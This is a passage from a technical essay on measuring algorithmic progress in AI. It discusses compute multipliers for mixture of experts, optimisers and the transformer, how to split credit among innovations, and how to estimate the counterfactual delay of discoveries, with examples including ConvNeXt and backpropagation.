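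The 20× comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They found that splitting the experts into smaller pieces improves the model, and fitted a scaling law to more than 100 runs. The law implies that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and that the advantage passes 40× beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. Both budgets are for the mixture-of-experts model, so in the notation used here the first result is f(2 × 10²¹) = 20. Their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, only a small fraction of them in use at once, so the 40× is a very long extrapolation.

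The gap between the two studies is wider than 7 versus 20, because the 20 is for the smaller budget, 10²⁰ FLOP. At that budget, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives only about 4.5×. Tian and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, which may have held back some models more than others. They also used a sparser design, with a smaller fraction of the parameters active, and the two teams defined the size of an expert differently.

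An older study, published by Clark and colleagues in 2022, concluded instead that the advantage of mixture of experts shrinks as models grow and eventually disappears. They had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Both later teams object to this because larger models need more text, and mixture-of-experts models need more than dense ones. In Tian and colleagues' test, the dense model improved faster at first and the mixture-of-experts model caught up later. Using the same amount of data for every model would therefore have made mixture of experts look worse as the models grew.

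Some of the dispute is about which designs the name "mixture-of-experts" covers. Gundlach and colleagues study innovations up to 2023 and note that people have since found better ways to increase the number of experts. A multiplier of 2 may be reasonable for the early designs but too low for later ones. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also allows for both kinds of result, since it gives conditions under which adding experts mostly changes the scaling law's constants, not its exponents.

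All of these multipliers count only FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model also has to keep all its parameters in memory and send tokens between chips, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) criticises existing scaling laws, including both of those above, for ignoring this overhead. The saving in time or money could therefore be well below 7×. Sanderson and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million and was no better. The two models also differed in their data, chips, attention and numerical precision, so it is hard to tell how much of this 11-fold difference came from the mixture-of-experts design.

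The evidence best supports a multiplier for modern mixture of experts that is several times larger than 2× at large budgets and grows with scale. The 7× figure is better supported because Tian and colleagues tuned both kinds of model and checked the prediction with a large run.

### Gains that shrink

Some innovations help small models most. In the optimiser tests by Wen and colleagues, the fastest alternatives to AdamW, such as Muon and Soap, treat the parameters of each layer as a grid and adjust them together instead of one by one. Their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4× for models with 100 million parameters to about 1.1× for models with 1.2 billion.

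If that trend continued, these optimisers would barely help in a frontier model, but the trend may not be real. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly for good settings only in models of up to about half a billion parameters, and extrapolated settings for the largest ones. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) describes similar experiments with different rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a model gets wider. With those rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Another team had reported a steady 2× speedup for Muon over a similar range.

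The error here is a version of unequal tuning. If a method is well tuned at one size and badly tuned at the next, its multiplier will appear to shrink even if the method itself is just as good. If the baseline is instead tuned less well at larger sizes, the new method will seem to gain from scale.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) contains a clearer case. The optimisers Lion and Signum use only the direction of each parameter's update, not its size. With enough text per update, they could beat AdamW in small models, but they lost this advantage as the models grew. At 720 million parameters, the best optimisers in that study were AdEMAMix and MARS. Wen and colleagues favoured Muon and Soap, and they attribute most of the disagreement to the amount of text per update and to different learning rates. No optimiser has yet kept a large, undisputed lead at every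 size.

Data filtering may even go from helping to hurting as runs get larger. Developers usually remove low-quality pages from their training text, and small models learn faster as a result. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that this benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. One plausible reason is that strict filtering leaves less text, so a large run would have to reuse the same pages many times. If the result holds, filtering's multiplier would fall from above 1 in a small run to below 1 in a sufficiently large one.

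Other innovations start below 1 and improve as scale increases. Sanderson and colleagues found that the innovations they had classed as compute-dependent were harmful in their smaller model and had roughly no net effect in the larger one. The transformer may also be worse than the LSTM below about 10¹³ FLOP, where their fitted curves cross, although that is at the very bottom of the range anyone tested.

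Laboratories usually test new ideas on small models because large runs are expensive. They are therefore likely to reject ideas that only help at large scale, and to spend time on others that work less well there. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Researchers can address this by testing an idea at three or four model sizes, retuning at each, and looking at how the multiplier changes with size as well as how large it is.

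### How far to trust the extrapolation

The claim that the transformer is worth hundreds or thousands of times more compute depends on extending two lines far beyond the data. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from there to 1.3 × 10²², about five orders of magnitude. Fixing the transformer's budget requires a longer extrapolation, because the matching LSTM would need 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

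A straight line can fit its data very well and still predict poorly at that distance. The statistical error on the LSTM's exponent is only about 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues say that the larger uncertainties come from tuning, the data and the assumed floor. They tested this by varying the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25% in each direction, while holding the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP constant. Their estimate of the total gain from all innovations between the LSTM and the models of 2023 is 3,360×, but with the altered exponents it ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

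A 25% change moves one exponent by only 0.0065 in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues check their results against an earlier study of transformers, which found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 depending on the setup. That range is about as wide as the one they tested.

They also report a much wider range, from 17× to 2.16 million×, which they got by changing the exponent without adjusting the constant in front of it. This range is less informative because it changes the predicted losses at budgets where they had trained models, so some of its scenarios contradict the experiment.

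The LSTM results are the less reliable half of the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate in the same way as the transformer's, found that one layer worked better than two, and turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, after finding that it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they took most of the other settings from 2017 work by Melis and colleagues, who used far less text. They also found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. They acknowledge that a thorough search of the settings at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent.

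The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, but 19.3 million of them were in the table that represents the tokens (50,257 tokens with 384 numbers each). Only about 1.2 million were in the LSTM itself, compared with about 16 million outside the table in the largest transformer. Small models and the treatment of this table also misled Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. An exponent fitted to models with such a large share of their parameters in the table could shift as the rest of the network grows.

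The other detail is that training traced the LSTM's errors back through at most 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens in a passage. This handicaps the LSTM. But 128 tokens is a short passage, and the transformer's ability to connect distant words would probably help it more on longer ones. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The comparison also leaves out later recurrent designs such as xLSTM, an updated version of the LSTM. It measures the gap between the transformer and the pre-2017 LSTM, which is the right baseline for a historical comparison. It does not show that every recurrent network must scale worse than a transformer.

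Other experiments give mixed support. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, and that LSTMs are more efficient at small scales. But some work on language and translation found that changing the architecture made little difference to the exponent. There is fairly good evidence that transformers gain on LSTMs as compute grows, but the rate is much less certain, and the size of the multiplier at 2023 budgets depends almost entirely on that rate.

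Anson Ho, whose estimate of the transformer's value appears above, discusses these experiments in a post for Epoch AI. He thinks they strengthen the case for scale-dependence, but he is wary of relying too heavily on a single paper and calls the extrapolation heroic. He points out that the scale-dependence might itself depend on scale, so a gap in slopes between tiny models may narrow or widen at larger scales. He also notes that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that this is easier to explain by better data (which the experiments did not vary) than by innovations that need more compute to be useful.

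Ho was writing about an earlier version of the results, so the numbers differ between sources. His post gives a total gain of over 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP. Forethought's article gives 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, and 91× for the transformer at 2017 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their fits, and the 91× is now 77×. The current total of 3,360× is lower partly because it is for a smaller budget, but even at 10²³ FLOP, the revised curves put a modern transformer only about 8,000× ahead of an LSTM.

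## Splitting a result between the steps that produced it

The multipliers for the transformer, which run into the hundreds at large budgets, are for the whole design. But its inventors built it mostly from parts that other people had published in the previous three years. If you count the transformer as one step, the history of language models has a very large advance in 2017. If you count each part separately, you have to divide the same gain among them, and there are several ways to do that.

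### Where the transformer's parts came from

In 2014, a typical neural translator had an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, usually a recurrent network such as an LSTM, compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and the decoder wrote the translation from that list. This worked badly for long sentences because the list was the same length however long the sentence was.

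In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a separate list for each source word. Their decoder uses attention, which the transformer later relied on, to draw on the most relevant source words as it writes each word of the translation. They measured translations in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one written by a person. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still higher than the older design trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

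Both halves of that translator were still recurrent, so it had to process words one at a time. In 2016, Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues used attention to relate the words of a single sentence to one another, which people now call self-attention, but they did so inside a modified LSTM.

The same year, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, dropped recurrence altogether. Their model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other, and the basic version ignores word order. That version got 86.3% of the test pairs right, the same as Cheng's model, with 382,000 parameters instead of 3.4 million (excluding the table of words). Adding self-attention and a rough measure of the distance between words raised this to 86.8%. The model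 could process all the words in parallel, but it only sorted pairs of sentences into three classes and couldn't write text. It also made predictable mistakes. When one sentence described horses pulling a carriage with a dog in it, and the other described the horses riding in a carriage pulled by a dog, it classified the second as following from the first.

Several other parts came from elsewhere:

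- Residual connections add a block's input back to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this version in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They noted that people had studied such shortcuts for a long time, and that highway networks, developed at about the same time, had shortcuts with gates.
- Layer normalisation came from Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton in 2016.
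- Adam, the optimiser that AdamW later modified, was the work of Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who presented it in 2015.
- Subword tokens break rare words into common pieces, so that a model can handle words it has never seen. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch applied them to translation in 2015.

### What the 2017 paper added

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues combined these parts and removed the recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). To their knowledge, theirs was the first model to turn one sequence into another using self-attention with no recurrence or convolution. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, had proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, and had worked with three others on the 2016 model that compared pairs of sentences.

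Another of them, Noam Shazeer, proposed three further changes. One was the sinusoidal position encoding, which has no parameters to learn. A second was splitting attention into several heads, which are smaller attention calculations that run in parallel and can each track a different relation between words.

His remaining change was to divide the attention scores by the square root of d, the length of the lists being compared. Each score is the sum of d products. If the entries are independent with a variance of 1, the score has a variance of d. With d = 64, a typical score is about 8, and some are much larger. Scores that large put nearly all the weight on one word and leave the model with almost nothing to learn from. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings a typical score down to about 1.

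Vaswani and colleagues also published a table of ablations for English-to-German translation. The standard model scored 25.8 BLEU.

| Change to the standard model | BLEU | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 | −0.9 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 | −0.5 |
| Thirty-two heads instead of eight | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Learned positions instead of fixed waves | 25.7 | −0.1 |

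Dropout and label smoothing, which trains a model to keep a little probability on the wrong answers, were both borrowed. Removing dropout hurt performance more than going back to a single attention head. The new position encoding did no better than the learned one, which others had already used.

The table can't show how much the central idea contributed, because none of its rows restores recurrence or removes attention, the residual connections, the normalisation or the scaling of the scores. The evidence for dropping recurrence comes from comparisons with other people's systems. Google's existing recurrent translator is a useful comparison because it already had attention and subword tokens. It scored 24.6 on the main German test after 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, while the smaller transformer scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about seven times less. The true multiplier must be higher than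 seven, since the transformer also translated better, but it reflects all the differences between the two systems, including any in tuning.

### Why credit depends on order

Suppose changes A and B each give a compute multiplier of 1.1 when added alone to the reference algorithm, but give a multiplier of 3 together. If A came first, then in a history of the field A would get credit for 1.1× and B for 3/1.1, or about 2.7×. If B came first, the credits would be swapped. The later change gets 91% of the credit on a log scale (ln 2.73 / ln 3 ≈ 0.91), even though the two are equally useful.

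Removing each change from the finished recipe gives yet another answer. Without A, the multiplier falls from 3× to 1.1×, so A seems to be worth 2.7×, and the same is true of B. Multiplying the two gives 7.4×, more than twice the actual 3×, while multiplying the gains from adding each one alone gives only 1.21×.

The Shapley value divides the total with nothing left over. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out what a group of people earn by cooperating. To find one member's share, you list every order in which the members could have joined, work out how much that member added in each order, and take the average. For multipliers, you average the logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

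1. If A comes first, it contributes ln 1.1 = 0.095.
2. If A comes second, it contributes ln 2.73 = 1.003.
3. The average is 0.549, and e^0.549 is 1.73.

B also gets 1.73×, and 1.73 × 1.73 = 3. If B alone had given 1.5× instead of 1.1×, the split would have been 1.48× for A and 2.02× for B.

This method requires measuring every combination of changes, so the work grows quickly. Four changes need 16 recipes and ten need 1,024, each with its own tuning. The method also gives every order of the changes equal weight, including orders that could never have happened, such as inventing multi-head attention before attention.

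The more serious problem is that the split depends on how you list the changes. Suppose neither A nor B does anything without the other, so each gets half the credit on a log scale. If A is then listed as two steps, both essential, each of the three items gets a third, and A's total credit rises from 1.73× to 2.08× without any new experiment.

### Parts that suit one another

Gundlach and colleagues compared the combined gain from post-2017 changes to the transformer with the product of the separate gains. Their older-style transformer differs from the modern one in its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains, estimated by swapping one component at a time, multiply to 3.55×, but the combined gain was only 1.33×. For all the changes since the LSTM, they predicted 21.7× and measured 7.9×. Both predictions are too high by a factor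 of about 2.7, but the second result adds little to the first because the 21.7× includes the 3.55×.

The same kind of interaction could explain both this pattern and the seemingly opposite one in the example with A and B, where the combined gain was larger than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the separate gains by removing components from a finished recipe, and removal overestimates the total in the example too.

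They explain this with an analogy to cars. The engine of Ford's 1908 Model T might run far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because nothing around it was designed for it. You would then overestimate how much better modern engines are. In the same way, an old position encoding may do worse in a modern transformer than it did with the other components of its time. Similarly, the optimiser Adam clearly helps transformers, but many of the best LSTMs used older optimisers.

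If there had been only two changes, removal estimates that multiply to 3.55× and a true total of 1.33× would imply that adding one change alone to the old recipe made it worse on average, with a multiplier of about 0.7. A laboratory that tried the changes one at a time would have rejected at least one of them.

The interaction may be weaker than this, however. The 1.33× comes from fitted curves, while the separate estimates appear to come from individual runs. Individual runs give a combined gain of 2.7×, and the predicted 3.55× would be only 1.3 times that. Poor tuning could also produce this pattern, because a component that needs settings the experimenters didn't try will look incompatible with the rest of the recipe.

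When Gundlach and colleagues add up the field's past gains, they shrink each one in proportion, on a log scale, until together they match the measured total. Moving the normalisation was worth 1.87× in their ablations, close to one of Amodei's medium multipliers. Shrunk to fit a total of 1.33×, that gain becomes about 1.15×, which is smaller than one of his small multipliers.

### A result made of small steps

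In image recognition, a long series of small changes once matched an apparent breakthrough. For most of the 2010s, the best systems were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. A popular one was ResNet, for which He and colleagues developed residual connections. In 2020, researchers applied the transformer to images by cutting them into patches and treating the patches like words. These vision transformers soon beat convolutional networks, and many people credited attention.

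Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They changed a ResNet one design choice at a time to make it more like Swin, a leading vision transformer, but never added attention. They called the result ConvNeXt. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that each version classified correctly, out of 1,000 possible categories, and how much arithmetic it needed per photograph.

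| Step | Accuracy (%) | Change | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.13 | | 4.09 |
| Modern training recipe | 78.82 | +2.69 | 4.09 |
| Different number of blocks at each stage | 79.36 | +0.54 | 4.53 |
| Cutting the image into patches | 79.51 | +0.15 | 4.42 |
| Filtering each channel separately | 78.28 | −1.23 | 2.35 |
| Widening the network | 80.50 | +2.22 | 5.27 |
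| Making blocks widest in the middle | 80.64 | +0.14 | 4.64 |
| Moving the filter to the start of the block | 79.92 | −0.72 | 4.07 |
| Enlarging the filter from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.57 | +0.65 | 4.15 |
| Replacing the activation function | 80.62 | +0.05 | 4.15 |
| Using fewer activation functions | 81.27 | +0.65 | 4.15 |
| Using fewer normalisation layers | 81.41 | +0.14 | 4.15 |
| Switching to layer normalisation | 81.47 | +0.06 | 4.46 |
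| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 81.97 | +0.50 | 4.49 |
| Swin, for comparison | 81.30 | | 4.50 |

The original ResNet was 5.17 points behind Swin, and a newer training recipe alone closed just over half of the gap. The recipe included AdamW, more heavily altered training images, and 300 passes through the data instead of 90. This is the problem of unequal tuning again, since people had been comparing new transformers with networks trained with an older recipe.

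None of the later steps looks like a breakthrough. The biggest, widening the network, follows directly from the step before it. Filtering each channel separately cut the arithmetic by nearly half and lowered accuracy by 1.23 points. Widening the network then raised accuracy by 2.22 points but added back more arithmetic than had been cut. Counted as one step, the two changes gained 0.99 points. Moving and enlarging the filter are a similar pair. Together they lowered accuracy by 0.07 points but reduced the arithmetic by about a tenth. Some of the other changes are too small to tell from chance, because accuracy typically varied by about 0.1 points between training runs.

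The order of the steps mattered too. Earlier work had found that layer normalisation makes an ordinary ResNet worse, but it helped slightly after the other changes. The last step made training fail until Liu and colleagues added extra normalisation layers.

"A ConvNet for the 2020s" reports that all of ConvNeXt's design choices had already appeared in research on convolutional networks over the previous decade, "separately, but not collectively". Someone could in principle have built ConvNeXt without the transformer, but its designers took every one of those choices from vision transformers, so the transformer still deserves credit for showing which ones to combine.

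ConvNeXt greatly weakened the claim that attention was the decisive idea in image recognition. A larger version scored 83.60%, against 83.50% for the matching Swin, and ConvNeXt kept up when both were trained on 14 million images instead of 1.2 million. It also roughly matched plain vision transformers when built in the same shape. But ConvNeXt had an advantage, because Liu and colleagues improved it step by step and left Swin as it was. They also expect attention to work better for some tasks, such as combining images with other kinds of data. Their results cover only images, where nearby points matter most, so they don't show that a convolutional network could replace the transformer for language.

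### Counting the entries in a list

Another way to decide whether progress is lumpy is to list and count the innovations in a modern system. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compiled the most useful list for this. His 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogues 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It includes techniques that the developers reported using in these models or their predecessors, and some that they cited as inspiration.

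The transformer is one entry on his list, and so is raising a constant in the formula for rotary positions. Two other ideas get two entries each, one for the original work and one for DeepSeek's later work on it. They are fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to supply missing text between two passages, and multi-token prediction, which trains it to predict several tokens ahead.

The total for the same five models varies widely with the counting rules. Merging the duplicate entries leaves 34, and also treating the new constant as part of rotary positions leaves 33. Barnett marks 13 entries as faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations, such as FlashAttention and methods for spreading training over many chips. These save time or memory but have a compute multiplier of about 1, so someone interested only in compute would leave them out, leaving 20. Replacing the transformer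 with six of its parts that are still in use (attention, self-attention, the removal of recurrence, multiple heads, scaled scores and residual connections) would instead raise the original 36 to 41.

The choice also affects Barnett's conclusions. He wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow research, so he estimated how much compute went into the experiments behind each innovation. By his estimates, a limit of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations, or half. But 11 of those 18 are faster ways of doing equivalent calculations, which usually need little testing. Without the 13 innovations of that kind, the same limit would have allowed only 7 of 23, or 30%.

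Barnett acknowledges that he counts only the work that introduced or tested each innovation, not the research it built on. As a result, AdamW is on the list but Adam isn't, and mixture of experts appears only in DeepSeek's 2024 version, although Shazeer and colleagues had published a version for language models in 2017. This doesn't undermine his estimates of the compute behind each entry, but it makes the list a poor guide to how many ideas a modern model depends on.

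### Setting the boundary before measuring

The best protection against choosing a list of innovations to suit the answer is to write the list before measuring anything. The first step is to name the reference algorithm in full. One innovation is then the smallest change to that algorithm that leaves a working model at equal compute, after retuning. Two changes that only work together count as one, and anything already in the reference algorithm doesn't count.

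Under this rule, ConvNeXt's filtering of each channel separately and its widening of the network count as one innovation, because the wider network uses the compute that the separate filtering saves. The separate layers for shrinking the image and the extra normalisation also count as one, because those layers could not be trained without it.

How to split the credit for the transformer depends on which earlier system you compare it with. Google's recurrent translator already had attention and subword tokens, so neither counts as new in that comparison. Replacing recurrence with self-attention and adding position encodings count as one innovation, because the model could not tell word order without the encodings. Multiple heads and scaled attention scores count as two more, provided the model still trains without them. If you start from a translator of early 2014 instead, attention also counts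 as an innovation, which increases the total and reduces the 2017 paper's share of it.

The published result should first give the multiplier for the whole bundle, because that doesn't depend on how the credit is divided. For each item, it should then say whether the figure comes from adding the item to the old recipe or removing it from the new one. If there are only three or four items, it is practical to measure all 8 or 16 combinations with small models and calculate each item's Shapley value from the results.

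## Estimating how long the idea would otherwise have taken

A compute multiplier measures how much compute an innovation saves, but not how much difference its discoverers made. That depends on the counterfactual delay, the extra time others would have needed to find the same idea. If a rival would have found it a month later, the discoverers made little difference.

A simple way to combine delay with size is to multiply the natural logarithm of the compute multiplier by the delay in years. A 10× idea found three months early scores ln(10) × 0.25, or about 0.6. A 1.3× idea that nobody else would have found for ten years scores ln(1.3) × 10, or about 2.6. By this measure, the small idea contributed more than four times as much as the large one. On a graph of log effective compute over time, the score is the area between the line with the discoverers and the line without them. A score of 1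 is like giving the field 2.7 times as much effective compute for a year.

The formula assumes that the multiplier stays constant throughout the delay, which is wrong for scale-dependent innovations, and that the idea doesn't speed up later ideas. One contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines a science with one important discovery a year, which must be made in order. Making one discovery a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year, so the benefit lasts as long as the sequence does. An idea that others build on can therefore be worth far more than its score.

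### Multiple discovery

The most direct evidence that an idea would soon have been found anyway is that someone else found it independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone within hours of each other. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes their list as an attempt to show that discoveries depend more on the state of knowledge than on individuals.

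The gaps between discoverers on Ogburn and Thomas's list vary widely. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both appear under oxygen in 1774, but Kant's theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas comes 41 years before Laplace's. You can make almost any two discoveries match if you describe them loosely enough. Ogburn and Thomas acknowledged that Laplace's version had more scientific detail, and that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's.

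The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. One of his best pieces of evidence, given in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that the chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished and other people rediscovered them. Merton (1963) added that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple, since scientists, historians, lawyers and many others had pointed it out repeatedly over the previous century and a half.

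Critics reply that rediscoveries stop once somebody publishes the idea. Without the first discoverer, rivals might have made a one-time discovery the following month, or nobody might have made it for a century. Ogburn used the same fact to defend his list, writing that a list of inventions made only once would prove little because nobody has a reason to invent something already well known. He was right, but this also means that hardly any discovery could count as evidence against Merton.

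Multiples can also be common even when no discovery is inevitable. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, about 368 apples are reached by no one, 368 by one person, and 264 by two or more. More than 40% of the apples that anyone reaches are therefore multiples, even though over a third of all the apples are never reached.

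When news of a discovery spreads quickly, fewer rivals duplicate it, even if they were just as close to finding it themselves. Suppose that rivals would take another year on average to find an idea, and are equally likely to find it at any moment. If news of the first discovery reaches everyone within a month, the chance that somebody else finds the idea in that time is 1 − e^(−1/12), or 8%. If the news takes six months, the chance is 39%, though the counterfactual delay is still a year. AI researchers usually post their papers online as soon as they finish them, so the small number of exact duplicates is weak evidence of how long the delays are. The problem is less severe because rivals who had nearly finished often publish anyway.

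John Wentworth, who started the LessWrong discussion, was looking for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One of his examples was Claude Shannon's information theory, because the nearest earlier work he knew of was 20 years older and lacked its central ideas. Another contributor objected that such claims are hard to verify unless people ignored the discovery for a long time. If they took it up quickly, the field may have been ready for it, and rivals may have heard the news before they could finish their own work.

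Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance pass that test, because scientists ignored them from 1865 until three others rediscovered them in 1900. Mendel was 35 years ahead, but little would have changed without him, since the field took up his laws only when it would have had them anyway. The estimate should therefore measure the delay until people start using an idea rather than until somebody else writes it down.

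Antonie van Leeuwenhoek's work is a better example of a long delay that mattered. He built the best microscopes of the seventeenth century and kept his methods secret. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* reports that other lens-makers took many decades to catch up. They knew that lenses like his were possible but couldn't make them. Secrecy gives a cleaner test than publication because rivals have to find the method themselves.

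### Near misses, replications and expert opinion

If nobody rediscovered an idea, earlier papers may show how close others had come, but this evidence is easy to misread. Wentworth also listed Einstein's special relativity, recalling that Henri Poincaré and Hendrik Lorentz had the mathematics 20 years earlier without understanding it. In fact, Lorentz published a nearly complete set of the equations in 1904, and Poincaré corrected them in June 1905, the same month that Einstein submitted his paper. Without Einstein, the equations would probably have appeared at about the same time, but his interpretation of them could have taken years longer.

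A near miss may also mean either that somebody was about to take the last step, or that the last step was so hard that people who had everything else missed it. To tell which, you need to know how many people were trying and how long they had been stuck. The transformer's closest precursor came only a year before it, and one person worked on both, so there was little time for anyone else to get stuck.

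Another approach is to measure how long rivals took to copy the result. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek would probably have taken longer if o1 had never existed. It knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, and a team that knows this can commit people and chips to an approach it might otherwise have dropped after the first failures.

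Replication time can also overestimate how long the idea would otherwise have taken. A rival may take a year to copy a model because it has to raise money or wait for chips, even if it already had the idea. If the rival was halfway to the same result when the news came, the time from announcement to copy includes only the second half of its work.

Experts can take some of this into account, but they have their own biases. James Watson wrote that when he and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA, their competitors were perhaps months behind. His estimate is more believable because it makes his achievement look smaller. Rivals who say they were nowhere near the answer may just be gracious, and they can't know what their students would have worked out the following year.

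### The timing test in patent law

Courts make similar judgements when deciding whether an invention deserves a patent. In the United States, an invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. In *Graham v. John Deere*, the Supreme Court explained this rule as limiting patents to inventions that nobody would have devised or disclosed "but for the inducement of a patent". Abramowicz and Duffy argue in *The Inducement Standard of Patentability* (2011) that courts have largely ignored this standard and should make it their main guide.

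John Duffy's article *A Timing Approach to Patentability* (Lewis & Clark Law Review, 2008) had already proposed a way to apply it. He reasons that when a change in technology or in the market makes an obvious invention possible or worthwhile, competitors will produce it quickly, so an invention that appears soon after such a change was probably obvious. These changes are fairly easy to date, whereas people find it hard to judge how clever an invention was after they have seen it.

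Duffy tested the theory on past cases. He says it explains the courts' decisions well and led him to overlooked evidence about timing. His main example is the case that became the foundation of the obviousness rule, *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood*, a dispute from around 1850 over clay doorknobs. He found strong signs in the court record that the invention was an obvious response to a very recent technical development.

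The same reasoning works outside patent law. Edward Lorenz came across mathematical chaos in 1961 while simulating the weather on a computer. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion argues that the number of people running such simulations was growing fast, so someone else would soon have noticed chaos too. If Lorenz had been decades ahead of everyone else, it would be a strange coincidence that he found it so early in the history of computers.

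To apply the test to an AI innovation, you would list the chips, data and software it needs, find out when the last of them became available, and count the years until the innovation appeared. A short gap suggests that someone else would soon have produced it, but a long gap is harder to interpret because people may not have cared about the problem. Joseph Miller, writing in the Lewis & Clark Law Review, suggests asking whether people had long needed the invention and whether others had tried and failed to produce it.

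This question differs from the legal one in two ways. The legal question is what would have happened without the patent, while counterfactual delay depends on what would have happened without the discoverer. Also, the resources for an AI innovation seldom become available on a single date. Compute gets cheaper every year, so the date when an idea became practical depends on how much somebody was willing to spend.

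### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is the best-known case of repeated invention in AI. It works backwards from a network's error, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. Almost every modern neural network relies on it for training.

Engineers who calculated optimal flight paths used a close relative of backpropagation from about 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis as a way to track rounding errors in long calculations. Paul Werbos proposed a version for fitting statistical models in his 1974 PhD thesis, and in 1982 he published on using it in neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a paper in *Nature*, where they acknowledged that Parker and LeCun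 had found variants independently.

Three groups published within about two years of each other, so losing any one of them would probably have delayed the field by a year at most. Linnainmaa was some 15 years ahead of them, but his work, like Mendel's, doesn't seem to have influenced those who later made the same discovery, so neural network research would probably have gone much the same way without him.

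It is also hard to decide what counts as the same idea. Linnainmaa's method was general, but he was not trying to train neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that a network trained this way could develop useful internal features that nobody had designed. If that demonstration was the real advance, there were fewer rediscoveries than the list of names suggests.

It is less clear why so few people took an interest in backpropagation between 1974 and 1985. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (jefftk, 2017), an unnamed researcher at a large industrial laboratory said that people knew how to train networks with several layers decades before computers were powerful enough to make them useful. On this view, having backpropagation earlier would have helped the field very little. But a lack of computing power can't fully explain the neglect, because the demonstrations of 1986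 used tiny networks, and computers of the mid-1970s could probably have trained some of them. Neural networks had also been out of fashion since about 1970, so few people were looking for a way to train them.

### Why the Kaplan error lasted

Kaplan and colleagues published their recipe for dividing compute between model size and data in January 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in March 2022. The correction reduces the compute needed severalfold at large budgets, so it is surprising that nobody published it sooner. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that two explanations are each partly right. The error may have made little difference until training runs became very large, and researchers found it soon after it started to matter. It may also have been expensive to find, because doing so meant training many large models with different amounts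 of data.

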